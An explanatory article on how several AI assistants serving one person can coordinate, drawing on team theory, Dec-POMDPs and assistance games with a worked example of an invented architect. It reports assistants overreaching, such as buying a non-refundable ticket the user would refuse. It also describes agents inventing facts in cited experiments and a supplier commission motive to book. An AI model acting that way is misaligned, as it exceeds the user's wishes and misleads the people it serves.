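# Coordination among Several AI Assistants Serving One Person

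## Several assistants with partial knowledge of one person

An AI assistant is a software agent that can answer questions and act on a person's behalf, for example by sending a message, moving an appointment or paying for a ticket. One person can have several assistants. Each learns part of what the person wants by reading messages and receiving requests, but none learns all of it. Coordination among them means making sure their separate actions together produce a result the person would have chosen.

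Several fields study this problem. Since the 1950s, economists working on team theory have studied organizations whose members share a goal but have different information. Computer scientists study a version that unfolds over time, called the decentralized POMDP, and AI safety researchers study assistance games, in which a machine helps a human whose preferences it has to learn. The person the assistants serve is their principal. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) uses that word for a user whose goals, instructions, authority or resources an assistant is responsible for representing.

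### Why one person has several assistants

One person may have several assistants partly because different companies each release their own. In September 2026 alone, Meta, Booking.com and OpenAI all announced new ones. Meta's Muse can send emails, book travel and make payments (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*). Booking.com's Lola books trips, restaurants and concert tickets (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents that schedule meetings, arrange travel and help with budgets (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

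These products overlap. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists among its everyday uses a dot that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, and Meta says that Muse can lower a bill. Somebody who uses both may have two agents working on the same bill, with no obvious way for either to detect the other. For now, one person's assistants will mostly come from different companies, since OpenAI allows each member on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans one personal dot, according to its *Getting started with your dot*. That may change, as *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that users would soon be able to control several.

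Rough evidence suggests that people already use chatbots from several suppliers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* lists the share of adults for each brand, from 44 percent for ChatGPT and 24 percent for Gemini down to 3 percent for Character.ai. The shares add up to 116 percent, and since only about half of adults use chatbots, the average user has used more than two brands. This is only suggestive, because the question was about ever using a chatbot, and most chatbot use involves no permission to book or buy anything.

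Permissions further divide the work among assistants. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a dot works across the apps its user chooses to connect, and the user defines what it may do on its own. A person can let one company's agent read their calendar but not their bank accounts. Claude and ChatGPT can both access a user's bank accounts, but their privacy settings differ, according to Chen's *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (2026). Someone who cares about the difference might use one company's assistant for money and another's for everything else.

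Memory is limited too, because a language model can work with only so much text at once and suppliers often keep what an agent remembers in separate compartments. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes workplace agents that have one memory for each user in ChatGPT and another for each channel in the messaging service Slack, with no cross-referencing between them. A preference that a user mentions in ChatGPT therefore doesn't reach the same agent's memory in Slack, so even a single product can behave like two assistants in this respect.

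Finally, several agents can work at the same time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes multi-agent systems as the standard way to run work in parallel and mentions coding tools that now include teams of agents with a shared task list.

### Maya's three assistants

Take an invented person, Maya, an architect in Boston who has three assistants from three suppliers.

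| Assistant | What it reads | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Her work email and work calendar | Answer invitations, move appointments, book work trips through her employer's travel site |
| Travel | What she types into its app, and messages about the bookings it makes | Book and cancel flights and hotels on a stored card |
| Money | Her bank and card accounts, and price alerts | Pay bills, cancel orders that look like mistakes, buy things for up to $500 |

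The organizers of a conference in Denver write to Maya's work address and ask speakers to arrange their own flights. Her calendar assistant books one. That afternoon, Maya enters her travel dates in the travel app, and the travel assistant books another. Either booking would have been fine alone, but together they are an example of duplication, in which two or more assistants do a task that needed doing only once.

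Different actions can duplicate each other. If the calendar assistant had arranged for Maya to speak by video, the flight would have been just as unnecessary, even though it was booked only once. Some repetition is harmless, such as all three assistants checking a departure time. *M2HRI* (2026), a study of conversation between people and several robot agents, describes a related problem. Without coordination, each agent relied on its own local context, and the agents often answered at the same time. People saw this more as bad manners than as a technical fault.

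Next, the travel assistant reserves a hotel room, and the hotel's parent company takes a $310 deposit. The money assistant sees a charge from a company Maya has never paid before, assumes it is a mistake and cancels the reservation. The travel assistant sees that Maya has no room and books again, and this cycle could repeat for days. This is an example of conflict, in which assistants take actions that undo or obstruct each other. Assistants can also obstruct each other without cancelling anything, for instance if the calendar assistant accepts a client call for the hour when Maya's plane leaves.

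*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) draws on the work of Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston, who in 1990 defined coordination as "managing interdependencies between activities" in pursuit of a goal. They sorted these interdependencies into three classes. One activity may produce what another needs. Two activities may draw on the same resource, such as the credit left on Maya's card. Or two activities may have to fit together in time, like the client call and the flight. Conflicts fit this scheme easily. The double booking fits less well, since neither flight needed the other or got in its way. The closest thing they had to a shared resource was Maya's single need to be in Denver.

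In the third case, Maya hopes to visit Lisbon in June. The money assistant receives an alert for a non-refundable ticket at $380, available until midnight. A ticket that she could change or return costs $460. The assistant buys the cheaper one, which is well within its $500 limit. Maya would have refused it because her father is waiting for the date of an operation. She has already emailed a colleague to ask whether they could swap weeks of leave at short notice, but only the calendar assistant has read that email.

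An assistant overreaches when it acts beyond what the person authorized or would approve. The purchase broke no rule that Maya had set, but it was still overreach because she would have said no if asked. If she had agreed to the cheap ticket and then had to stay home, she would have lost the money through bad luck, and no assistant would have overreached.

Unlike duplication and conflict, overreach can happen with only one assistant, but having several makes it more likely. An assistant may make a purchase because it lacks evidence, held by another assistant, that would have stopped it. The assistants may also each spend an amount that Maya would accept by itself, while the total is well beyond what she would accept.

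### Shared payoff and separate evidence

In none of these cases did an assistant need bad intentions. To separate what an assistant is trying to achieve from what it knows, theorists start from a shared payoff: one number that measures how good an outcome is for Maya, and by which every assistant ranks the possible outcomes. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for what the calendar, travel and money assistants do. The payoff is then

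u(a₁, a₂, a₃, θ).

Because all three actions are in one formula, the value of the travel assistant's booking depends on whether the calendar assistant has booked too, and no assistant gains anything by acting first. The last term, θ, is the preference parameter, the unknown quantity that determines how good each outcome is for Maya. A realistic θ would be a long list of her tastes and priorities. Facts about the world, such as whether the fare will rise tomorrow, can enter the formula in the same way.

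Unequal knowledge of θ makes coordination hard even when there is only one assistant and it shares the human's objective. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyzes such a case, in which the human observes a changing preference and the assistant must infer it from what the human does.

In the Lisbon ticket example, θ has two possible values. Either Maya puts price first, and the non-refundable ticket is worth $80 more to her than the changeable one, or she puts flexibility first, and it is worth $200 less. (These figures and the probabilities below are illustrative.) A prior is the probability an assistant gives to each value of θ before it has any evidence about Maya in particular. Here, the prior is one half for each value.

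A signal is a piece of evidence, about θ or about the world, that a given assistant has seen. The money assistant has seen Maya cancel three subscriptions in a month. Suppose that 60 percent of people who put price first would do that, and 20 percent of people who put flexibility first. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each value of θ by the probability of the signal under that value, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

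P(price first | signal) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

On that belief the cheap ticket looks like a good buy. Its expected advantage is 0.75 × $80 − 0.25 × $200, or $10.

Suppose the probabilities for the calendar assistant's signal, the email about swapping leave, run the other way, at 20 percent if Maya puts price first and 60 percent if she puts flexibility first. If the two signals are independent given θ, an assistant that had seen both would be back at one half. The expected advantage of the cheap ticket would then be 0.5 × $80 − 0.5 × $200, a loss of $60. The money assistant did its arithmetic correctly but hadn't seen the email.

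The example gives every assistant the same prior, so they differ only in what they have seen. This simplification is common, but it may overstate how similar models from different companies are.

An information structure specifies who knows what when each decision is made, so it includes timing. If the travel assistant booked at 2:03 and the airline's confirmation of the first Denver flight reached it at 2:05, the confirmation came too late to help. The information structure also includes what each assistant knows about the others' actions. The double booking happened because the second assistant didn't know about the first one's purchase, though both knew that Maya had to be in Denver. Maya can change the information structure without changing anybody's goals or powers, for example by having all booking confirmations forwarded to all three assistants. Her permission settings can affect both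 what an assistant knows, through the right to read a mailbox, and what it can do, through the right to spend.

Maya's affairs also unfold over time, and an action can affect what an assistant will learn next. For a single decider in that position the usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of

- a set of states, each a full description of the true situation, which can include θ;
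- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s;
- a set of observations, with the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a has led to s′;
- a payoff for each step.

"Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing. "Partially observable" means that the decider sees the observations and never the state itself. It therefore keeps a belief b, a probability for every state, and updates it after each step:

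new b(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts where the action has led, and the factor in front of it corrects the prediction in light of the observation. This is Bayesian updating again, applied to a situation that moves. (The sign ∝ stands for the final rescaling.)

If the travel assistant were Maya's only helper, watching fares would fit this model well. The assistant could buy now, wait or ask her. It would learn about the fare by waiting and about θ by asking, and its belief b would summarize everything useful in its history. With three assistants, each has its own history and belief, and none can see the others' beliefs. A good choice for one assistant then depends on what the others have seen and will therefore do, so its own belief about the state no longer summarizes everything it needs. The Dec-POMDP extends the model to this case.

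### One principal or several

Much recent work on groups of assistants is about assistants that serve different people. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that belong to independent principals, such as family members whose agents negotiate a shared vacation. Unlike anyone in that example, Maya has authority over all the assistants involved. When they disagree about whether she needs a hotel room, the right answer is hers, even if none of them knows it yet. The experiments in *Worse Together* also involve separate users with separate goals, so applying their results to Maya requires care.

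The reverse arrangement, one assistant for many people, also exists as a product. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and then uses together. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a formal version in which people's payoffs differ and some may gain by misrepresenting what they want. Maya has no such motive, because she does best when each of her assistants correctly understands what she tells it.

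In practice, the boundary between serving one person and involving others is blurry. Maya's calendar assistant reads her colleagues' messages and moves meetings that they attend. The review by Chen and colleagues covers 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but come to involve other people, some of whom never use the assistant. In the Maya example, other people count toward the payoff only as far as Maya cares about them, which limits what the example can represent.

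The other large simplification is that all three assistants rank outcomes by u with Maya's true θ in it, and give no separate weight to their suppliers' revenue or to the number of tasks they complete. They need not know θ, but they would all act on it if they did. This is a strong assumption when suppliers compete, since a travel assistant whose maker earns a commission on every booking has an obvious incentive to book. Bonk (2026), in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, reported in November that ChatGPT's agents can make purchases for their users, so such an incentive could cost users money directly. The assumption stays in place until near the end because it isolates the failures that come from divided knowledge alone.

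## How assistants should act when each has its own evidence

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner laid the foundations of team theory. Their *Team Decision Problems* was a discussion paper in 1955 and appeared in a statistics journal in 1962, and their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) suggested picturing each manager in a firm as a computer that a systems engineer programs in advance to respond to whatever information it receives. This description fits Maya's assistants better than it fitted managers, except that three companies programmed them, with no one engineer responsible for them all.

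### Choosing rules before the evidence arrives

The simplest team problem happens only once. Chance fixes the state of the world, which includes θ. Each assistant i sees a signal sᵢ and takes an action aᵢ without seeing what the others do. A decision rule γᵢ gives an action for every signal that the assistant might see, so aᵢ = γᵢ(sᵢ). The team chooses all its rules together, before any signal arrives, to make the expected payoff as large as possible:

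J(γ₁, …, γₙ) = E[u(γ₁(s₁), …, γₙ(sₙ), θ)].

E stands for the average over all states and signals, weighted by their probabilities. Everyone knows these probabilities and everyone knows the rules.

Choosing rules, and not just actions, helps the team coordinate. The calendar assistant can't see what Maya types into the travel app, but if it knows the travel assistant's rule, it can work out what the travel assistant will probably do and choose its own action to fit.

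A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set gives a higher expected payoff. It is person-by-person optimal if no assistant can raise the expected payoff by changing only its own rule. Yüksel and Saldi (2017) point out in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* that the second condition is the same as a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory. Team-optimal rules are always person-by-person optimal, because an improvement by one assistant would be an improvement for the team. But person-by-person optimal rules may not be team-optimal, even when no assistant has private information.

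Suppose the travel and money assistants each record their work on Maya's trips in either a shared calendar (A) or a shared spreadsheet (B). If both use the calendar, Maya can see everything at a glance, which is worth 10 to her. If both use the spreadsheet, the record is clumsier and worth 6. If they use different ones, the record is split and worth 0.

| | Money assistant uses A | Money assistant uses B |
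|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant uses A | 10 | 0 |
| Travel assistant uses B | 0 | 6 |

If both assistants use the spreadsheet, perhaps because it existed before the calendar, then either one would reduce the payoff from 6 to 0 by switching alone. The team is therefore stuck at a person-by-person optimum, even though both assistants can see from the table that the calendar is better. If an assistant believes the other will switch with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from switching and 6(1 − p) from staying, so it should switch only if p is above 3/8. An assistant that expects the other to carry on as before will put p close to zero. Maya could fix this by telling both to use the calendar.

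Larger teams can be harder to check in this way. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2018) considers the extreme case of infinitely many deciders whose cost function is an average over all of them. A change by any finite number of deciders then does not affect the average, so person-by-person optimality rules out very little.

### Radner's theorem

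Radner found conditions under which a team can't get stuck. It is easier to state them for a loss c, which the team wants to make small, than for a payoff. They are:

- The team is static, meaning that no assistant's action affects what another assistant sees.
- The loss is convex in all the actions taken together. For any two combinations of actions, the combination halfway between them has a loss no greater than the average of the two.
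- The loss is differentiable, so that it changes smoothly with the actions.
- The expected loss has a lower bound, and it is finite at the rules in question and stays finite under small changes to them.

Now suppose a set of rules is stationary. This means that, for every assistant and essentially every signal it might see, a small change in its own action would make no difference on average:

E[∂c/∂aᵢ | sᵢ] = 0.

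Radner's theorem is that such rules are team-optimal. If the loss is strictly convex, they are also the only team-optimal rules.

The reason is short enough to give here. Take stationary rules γ* and compare them with any other rules γ. A convex function lies above each of its tangents, so

c(γ) ≥ c(γ*) + Σᵢ (∂c/∂aᵢ) × (γᵢ(sᵢ) − γᵢ*(sᵢ)),

with the slopes measured at γ*. Now take averages. Once sᵢ is fixed, so is the change in assistant i's action, because both rules depend on nothing else. Each term in the sum is therefore a fixed number times an average slope of zero. The sum disappears and γ does no better than γ*. The finiteness conditions are there to make sure that these averages exist. Yüksel and Saldi present a later version, due to Krainak, Speyer and Marcus, in which those conditions are easier to check.

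The theorem doesn't apply to the record-keeping example because there is no action halfway between A and B. Letting the assistants randomize doesn't make it apply. If they independently choose A with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q), which is smooth but not concave. At p = q = 3/8 both slopes are zero, but the team earns 3.75, compared with 10 if both choose A and 6 if both choose B.

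The theorem is most useful when the loss is quadratic and all the uncertain quantities are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The best rules are then linear, so each assistant multiplies its signal by a constant and perhaps adds another constant. *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) derives this by substituting linear rules into the stationarity condition. With Gaussian signals, an assistant's best guess about θ is linear in its own signal, and so is its best guess about any other assistant's linear action. The condition becomes a set of linear equations with exactly one solution, and by Radner's theorem no more complicated rule can do better. *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) reaches the same result by showing that, under the best linear rules, the remaining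 error is independent of each assistant's signal, so no further function of that signal could reduce it.

*Near-Optimality of Linear Strategies for Static Teams with 'Big' Non-Gaussian Noise* (2016) suggests that linear rules can work well in some cases without the convenient assumption that noise follows a bell curve. It finds that they come close to the best possible in static teams whose signals mix many sources of noise. Convexity is a more important assumption. In *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025) use it, with some further conditions, to derive "shadow prices on information", which measure what the team would gain from slightly relaxing the requirement that each member act only on what it has observed.

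This may not fully carry over to Maya. Many of her choices are discrete, since an assistant either books a flight or doesn't. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general team problem is also NP-hard for discrete choices (*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites the result). One assistant's actions also affect what the others see. For example, when the travel assistant books a room, the money assistant sees a charge.

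Ho and Chu found that this second problem is sometimes harmless. If an assistant whose information depends on another's action also knows everything the other knew, it can work out the action without seeing it, and the problem reduces to a static one. The money assistant can't do this, because it sees the hotel charge but not the messages that led to it. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed how much difference this can make. According to *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015), he constructed a quadratic Gaussian problem that looks simple but whose best rules aren't linear, and nobody had found their explicit form.

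The next two examples are deliberately simple. Both are static, quadratic and Gaussian, so we can calculate exactly how much coordination helps.

### When the two actions add up

Maya is giving a talk in Denver and wants some time to prepare. Let θ be the number of hours she wants beyond what her schedule would normally leave her, or a negative number if she wants less. The calendar assistant can free a₁ hours by moving appointments, and the travel assistant can give her a₂ hours in Denver by booking an earlier flight. She cares only about the total, so the loss is

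(a₁ + a₂ − θ)².

Suppose θ has mean 0 and variance 1. Each assistant sees sᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ has mean 0 and variance τ² and is independent of everything else. The best estimate of θ from one signal is ρsᵢ, with

ρ = 1/(1 + τ²).

An accurate signal has ρ close to 1, and a very noisy one has ρ close to 0.

If each assistant ignores the other, it tries to supply the whole amount and sets aᵢ = ρsᵢ. Take τ² = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to 0.8. When Maya wants one extra hour, each assistant supplies 0.8 hours on average and she gets 1.6. To find the expected loss, suppose both assistants use some rule a = k·s. Then the loss is

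(2k − 1)² + 2k²τ².

The first term is the loss from aiming at the wrong total, and the second is the loss from noise. With k = 0.8 these are 0.36 and 0.32, for a total of 0.68. A single assistant would lose 1 − ρ, or 0.20, so adding a second assistant with equally good evidence more than triples the loss.

For the team rule, the stationarity condition says that the calendar assistant should supply what it expects Maya to want, minus what it expects the travel assistant to supply:

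a₁ = E[θ | s₁] − E[a₂ | s₁].

The first term on the right is ρs₁. If the travel assistant uses a₂ = k·s₂, the second is kρs₁, because the best guess about the other signal is the best guess about θ. So k = ρ − kρ, which gives

k = ρ/(1 + ρ).

With ρ = 0.8, k is about 0.44 and the loss falls to 0.11.

That is exactly what the assistants would achieve by sharing their signals. The best estimate of θ from both signals is (s₁ + s₂)/(2 + τ²), and k simplifies to 1/(2 + τ²). Each assistant therefore contributes its own part of this estimate, and the parts add up to the full estimate even though neither assistant sees it. The assistants need no messages here, provided the rule is in place beforehand.

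Changing the noise shows when it is most costly for the assistants to ignore each other.

| τ² | ρ | Ignoring each other | One assistant alone | Team rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Poorly informed assistants do nearly as well without coordinating as they would as a team, because each is so cautious that their two small efforts add up to about the right amount. They overshoot more as they get better at reading Maya. Once ρ is above 0.5, adding a second uncoordinated assistant does more harm than good. If both know exactly what she wants, she gets two hours for every hour she wanted, and the loss is the same as if neither had done anything.

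The team rule depends on each assistant knowing about the other. If Maya turned off the travel assistant and the calendar assistant kept using k = 0.44, the loss would be 0.36, compared with 0.20 if it acted as if it were alone.

Assistants can also do badly when each responds sensibly to what the other has been doing. Suppose both have been using k = 0.8, and both notice. The best reply to a partner that uses 0.8 is ρ(1 − 0.8), or 0.16. If both switch to 0.16 at the same time, they do far too little and lose 0.48. Repeated corrections would eventually bring both to 0.44, but Maya has only one talk in Denver, so the assistants have no chance to make them.

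The example also assumes that the two signals have independent errors. If both assistants had read the same email, the second signal would add nothing, and the best possible loss would be 0.20 again. (Mistakenly using k = 0.44 in that case would raise the loss only to 0.21.) Each assistant's individual accuracy doesn't determine how well they can do together. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026), which treats groups of AI systems as teams in Marschak and Radner's sense, includes an exactly solvable model in which a partner with the same individual statistics can be useless or can make the pair error-free. For example, if the right answer depends only on whether two coin flips match, an assistant that sees one coin learns nothing about the answer, but two assistants that each see a different coin can work it out together.

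### When the two actions have to match

On the day of the flight, the calendar assistant decides how early Maya leaves work and the travel assistant decides how early she flies. Let a₁ and a₂ be these two choices, in hours before her usual time, and let θ now be how early she would like to go. Each action should be close to θ. They should also be close to each other, since leaving work at noon for an evening flight wastes an afternoon, and leaving in the evening for an afternoon flight is worse. The loss is

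(a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)² + 2(a₁ − a₂)².

It treats the two kinds of mismatch as equally bad, though one might be worse for the person, for example if it makes them miss a flight. The signals work as before, with τ² = 1 and therefore ρ = 0.5.

If each assistant ignores the other and follows its own best estimate, the expected loss is 2.0, half from missing θ and half from the mismatch. The expected loss would also be 2.0 if they left Maya's usual schedule alone, so acting this way brings no improvement.

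For the team rule, stationarity requires 3a₁ = E[θ | s₁] + 2E[a₂ | s₁]. Trying a = k·s again gives 3k = ρ + 2kρ, so

k = ρ/(3 − 2ρ) = 0.25.

Each assistant moves half as far from the usual time as its own evidence suggests. The loss from missing θ rises from 1.0 to 1.25, but the loss from mismatch falls from 1.0 to 0.25, so the total falls from 2.0 to 1.5.

If one assistant sets both actions using only its own signal, both actions equal 0.5s, so they always match, and the loss is 1.0. This is lower than the loss under the best rule for two assistants that can't communicate, even though it ignores half the evidence. If the assistants share their signals, both can act on the same pooled estimate, and the loss is 0.67.

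| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 2.0 |
| Team rule, no messages | 1.5 |
| One assistant sets both actions from its own signal | 1.0 |
| Both act on shared signals | 0.67 |

In the previous example, the assistants' errors partly cancelled when their actions were added together. Here any disagreement between their signals causes a mismatch, which the assistants can reduce only by giving their evidence less weight. When the signals are equally accurate and about the same θ, one assistant does better than two silent ones if there is any penalty for mismatch.

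The ranking of the middle two arrangements can change when each assistant knows something about its own task. The calendar assistant may know that a client can meet only that afternoon, and the travel assistant may know that security lines are long. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the adjustments these facts require, so that the targets are θ + δ₁ and θ + δ₂. Suppose each adjustment has mean 0 and variance σ², is independent of everything else, and is known only to the assistant handling that task. A single assistant in charge of both tasks would then know only its own adjustment.

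Let w be the weight on the mismatch, which was 2 above. With w = 1, the loss is 4/3 + σ² under the team rule and 1 + (4/3)σ² with the single assistant. These are equal at σ² = 1, which is also the variance of Maya's own preference. So with this weight, the specialists do better when local circumstances vary more than her preference does. The threshold is very different for other weights.

| Weight on mismatch (w) | Local variance (σ²) above which two silent specialists do better |
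|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| Above about 2.4 | Never |

In the last row, no amount of local knowledge makes separate assistants do better than a single one. When matching is important, a specialist can hardly use what it knows, because moving its own action to suit a fact that the other assistant can't see mostly creates a mismatch. A single assistant can at least move both actions together. Specialist knowledge therefore favors separate assistants when the tasks are loosely connected, but that is one of several considerations in deciding who should hold authority.

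Sharing signals would beat both of these arrangements, and a short message may be enough if it contains the one thing the receiver needs for its decision. Groves and Radner studied a firm in which one manager divides a scarce resource among several enterprises, each of which knows its own production conditions. In their simplest version, the resource manager announces one number, in effect a price, and each enterprise replies with one number, its demand. The firm then does exactly as well as it would if every enterprise sent the resource manager a full report. It does worse than it would if everybody were told everything, but the percentage loss shrinks toward zero as the number of enterprises grows. These results depend on quadratic production functions, and the calculations also assume that conditions at different enterprises are independent.

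### What language models do with divided evidence

Assistants serving one person have the same goal, so they have no reason to hide anything from each other. In theory, if they can talk freely and honestly, they should do as well as one assistant that has all the evidence. Two experiments from 2026 found that language models often do worse than that.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model a whole problem, such as finding a path or solving a constraint puzzle. They then gave two copies half the information each and let them exchange messages. The "tax", a measure based on Marschak's 1955 work, is the drop in score from the first arrangement to the second. An ideal solo decider can't do worse than the pair, because it could always do what the pair would do. Real models aren't ideal, and the pair scored higher in a few cases.

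Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the weakest models succeeded roughly half as often when they worked in pairs, each holding half the information, as when they worked alone. Stronger models lost less, but even the best did worse in pairs. A single model could usually solve these tasks, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. In the failed conversations, agents invented facts that neither had been given, didn't ask each other for missing facts, answered without first combining their information, or accepted their partner's answer without checking it. Prompts aimed at these faults recovered a substantial part of the loss. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since more capable models lost less, newer ones probably do better in pairs.

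*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses team problems that are closer to office work, involving contracts, company filings, medical papers and code. Each problem has a small set of facts that are all necessary, and together sufficient, for the right decision. When the facts were spread over a team, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower on average than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the team members had to find the facts in longer documents. The examples above leave out this second difficulty because they assume an assistant always knows what its signal is. The calendar assistant may have access to Maya's email about swapping weeks of leave and still not recognize it as evidence about a plane ticket.

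Park and colleagues also trained a small model to do better as both a coordinator, which asks questions and makes the decision, and a participant, which answers from its documents. In one version they trained the participant first and then the coordinator, which resembles improving one decision rule at a time. In the other they trained both together. If teams of this kind easily got stuck at person-by-person optima, joint training should have had an advantage.

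On 36 contract problems, scores rose from about 12 percent to 23.3 percent with training in turn and 22.4 percent with joint training, but the models learned quite different habits. After joint training, the coordinator asked short questions and consulted every participant on every problem, while after training in turn it asked much longer questions and consulted everyone on only two thirds of the problems. These are small samples from one small model, so they are weak evidence about larger assistants. Better habits also didn't guarantee better decisions. On 26 problems about company mergers, which the training hadn't covered, the jointly trained coordinator still consulted everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 percent.

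## Assistance games with more than one assistant

In the team problems above, each assistant saw one signal and acted once, and Maya did nothing. Her real assistants would act many times, see some of the consequences and watch what she does. The Dec-POMDP extends the team problem to repeated actions and observations, and the assistance game also includes the person's actions.

### From Dec-POMDPs to assistance games

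A Dec-POMDP is a POMDP with more than one decider. As *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) defines it, it consists of

- a finite set of agents;
- a finite set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) contains one action from everybody;
- a set of possible observations for each agent;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a);
- observation probabilities O(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a);
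- one payoff u(s, a), which all the agents share.

The model also needs a starting distribution over states, and either a fixed number of steps or a discount on later payoffs. Each agent sees only its own observations, and its policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) draws such a policy as a tree. An assistant with four possible observations at each step has 4 possible histories after one step, 16 after two and 64 after three.

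The assistance game is a special case with two players. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under that name. The game begins with a randomly drawn state of the world and value of θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probabilities of the draw. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions at the same time, see what the other did and receive the same payoff, u(s, a₀, a₁, θ), where a₀ is the human's action and a₁ is the assistant's. The assistant is meant to help satisfy the human's tastes without acquiring them. For example, a robot that notices someone craves coffee in the morning should help them get coffee, not want some itself.

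Because the payoff is shared, the human has a reason to teach the assistant what she values. In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items in any mixture, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, a robot that sees two paperclips will conclude that she much prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot can take her to be nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Acting as though the assistant weren't there is therefore not always the human's best choice.

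The 2016 game assumes that both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and gives each player its own observations. This fits Maya's situation better, since she doesn't read every fare alert and her assistants don't hear her phone calls.

### Adding the other assistants

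Fickinger and colleagues extended the game to several humans. Nobody seems to have published a solution for several assistants that each have private evidence, and Emmons and colleagues list multiple assistants among the cases still to study. The game itself is easy to write down as a Dec-POMDP. Make the human player 0 and the assistants players 1 to n. Then

- the state is a pair (s, θ), in which s changes and θ doesn't;
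- player 0 sees θ, and perhaps part of s;
- assistant i never sees θ, but receives private signals whose probabilities may depend on both s and θ;
- everybody receives u(s, a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, θ).

For Maya, n is 3. The calendar assistant's private signals include her email about swapping weeks of leave, and the money assistant's include her cancelled subscriptions.

Solving the game is harder because the players' reasoning is circular. What the travel assistant should conclude from Maya's action depends on why she took it. Her reasons may depend on how she expects the travel assistant to interpret the action and on what she thinks the other two assistants already know. The most useful tool for handling this circularity comes from control theory.

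### The common information method

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) begins with a small example. Two deciders see a shared observation, and each also sees a private one. Each observation has two possible values, and each decider has two possible actions. A decider's rule assigns an action to each of the four combinations of shared and private values, so each decider has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules and the pair has 16² = 256 joint rules to compare.

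Once the shared observation is fixed, each decider needs only a rule for responding to its private observation. Each decider has 4 possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. Checking these pairs separately for each of the two values of the shared observation takes 32 comparisons instead of 256 and gives the same answer.

With many steps, the method works as follows.

1. Divide what each player knows into common information, which everyone has, and a private memory. For Maya's team, θ is part of her private memory.
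2. Imagine a coordinator that sees the common information and nothing else. It can't simply tell the travel assistant to book, because the right action may depend on something only the travel assistant has seen. It chooses a prescription γᵢ for each player, such as "book if Maya has entered dates in your app, and otherwise wait".
3. Treat the coordinator as the only decider. Its actions are the prescriptions, and what it can't see is the state of the world, θ and all the private memories. Its problem is then an ordinary POMDP, and everything useful in its history fits into a belief b(s, θ, m₁, …, mₙ), where mᵢ is the memory of assistant i.
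4. Work backward from the last step. The value of a belief is what the best prescriptions can earn now and later:

   Vₜ(b) = max over (γ₀, …, γₙ) of E[u + Vₜ₊₁(b′)],

   where b′ is the belief after the coordinator has seen whatever becomes common next.
5. Give the solution back to the players. Each one computes b from the common information, looks up its prescription and applies it to its private memory.

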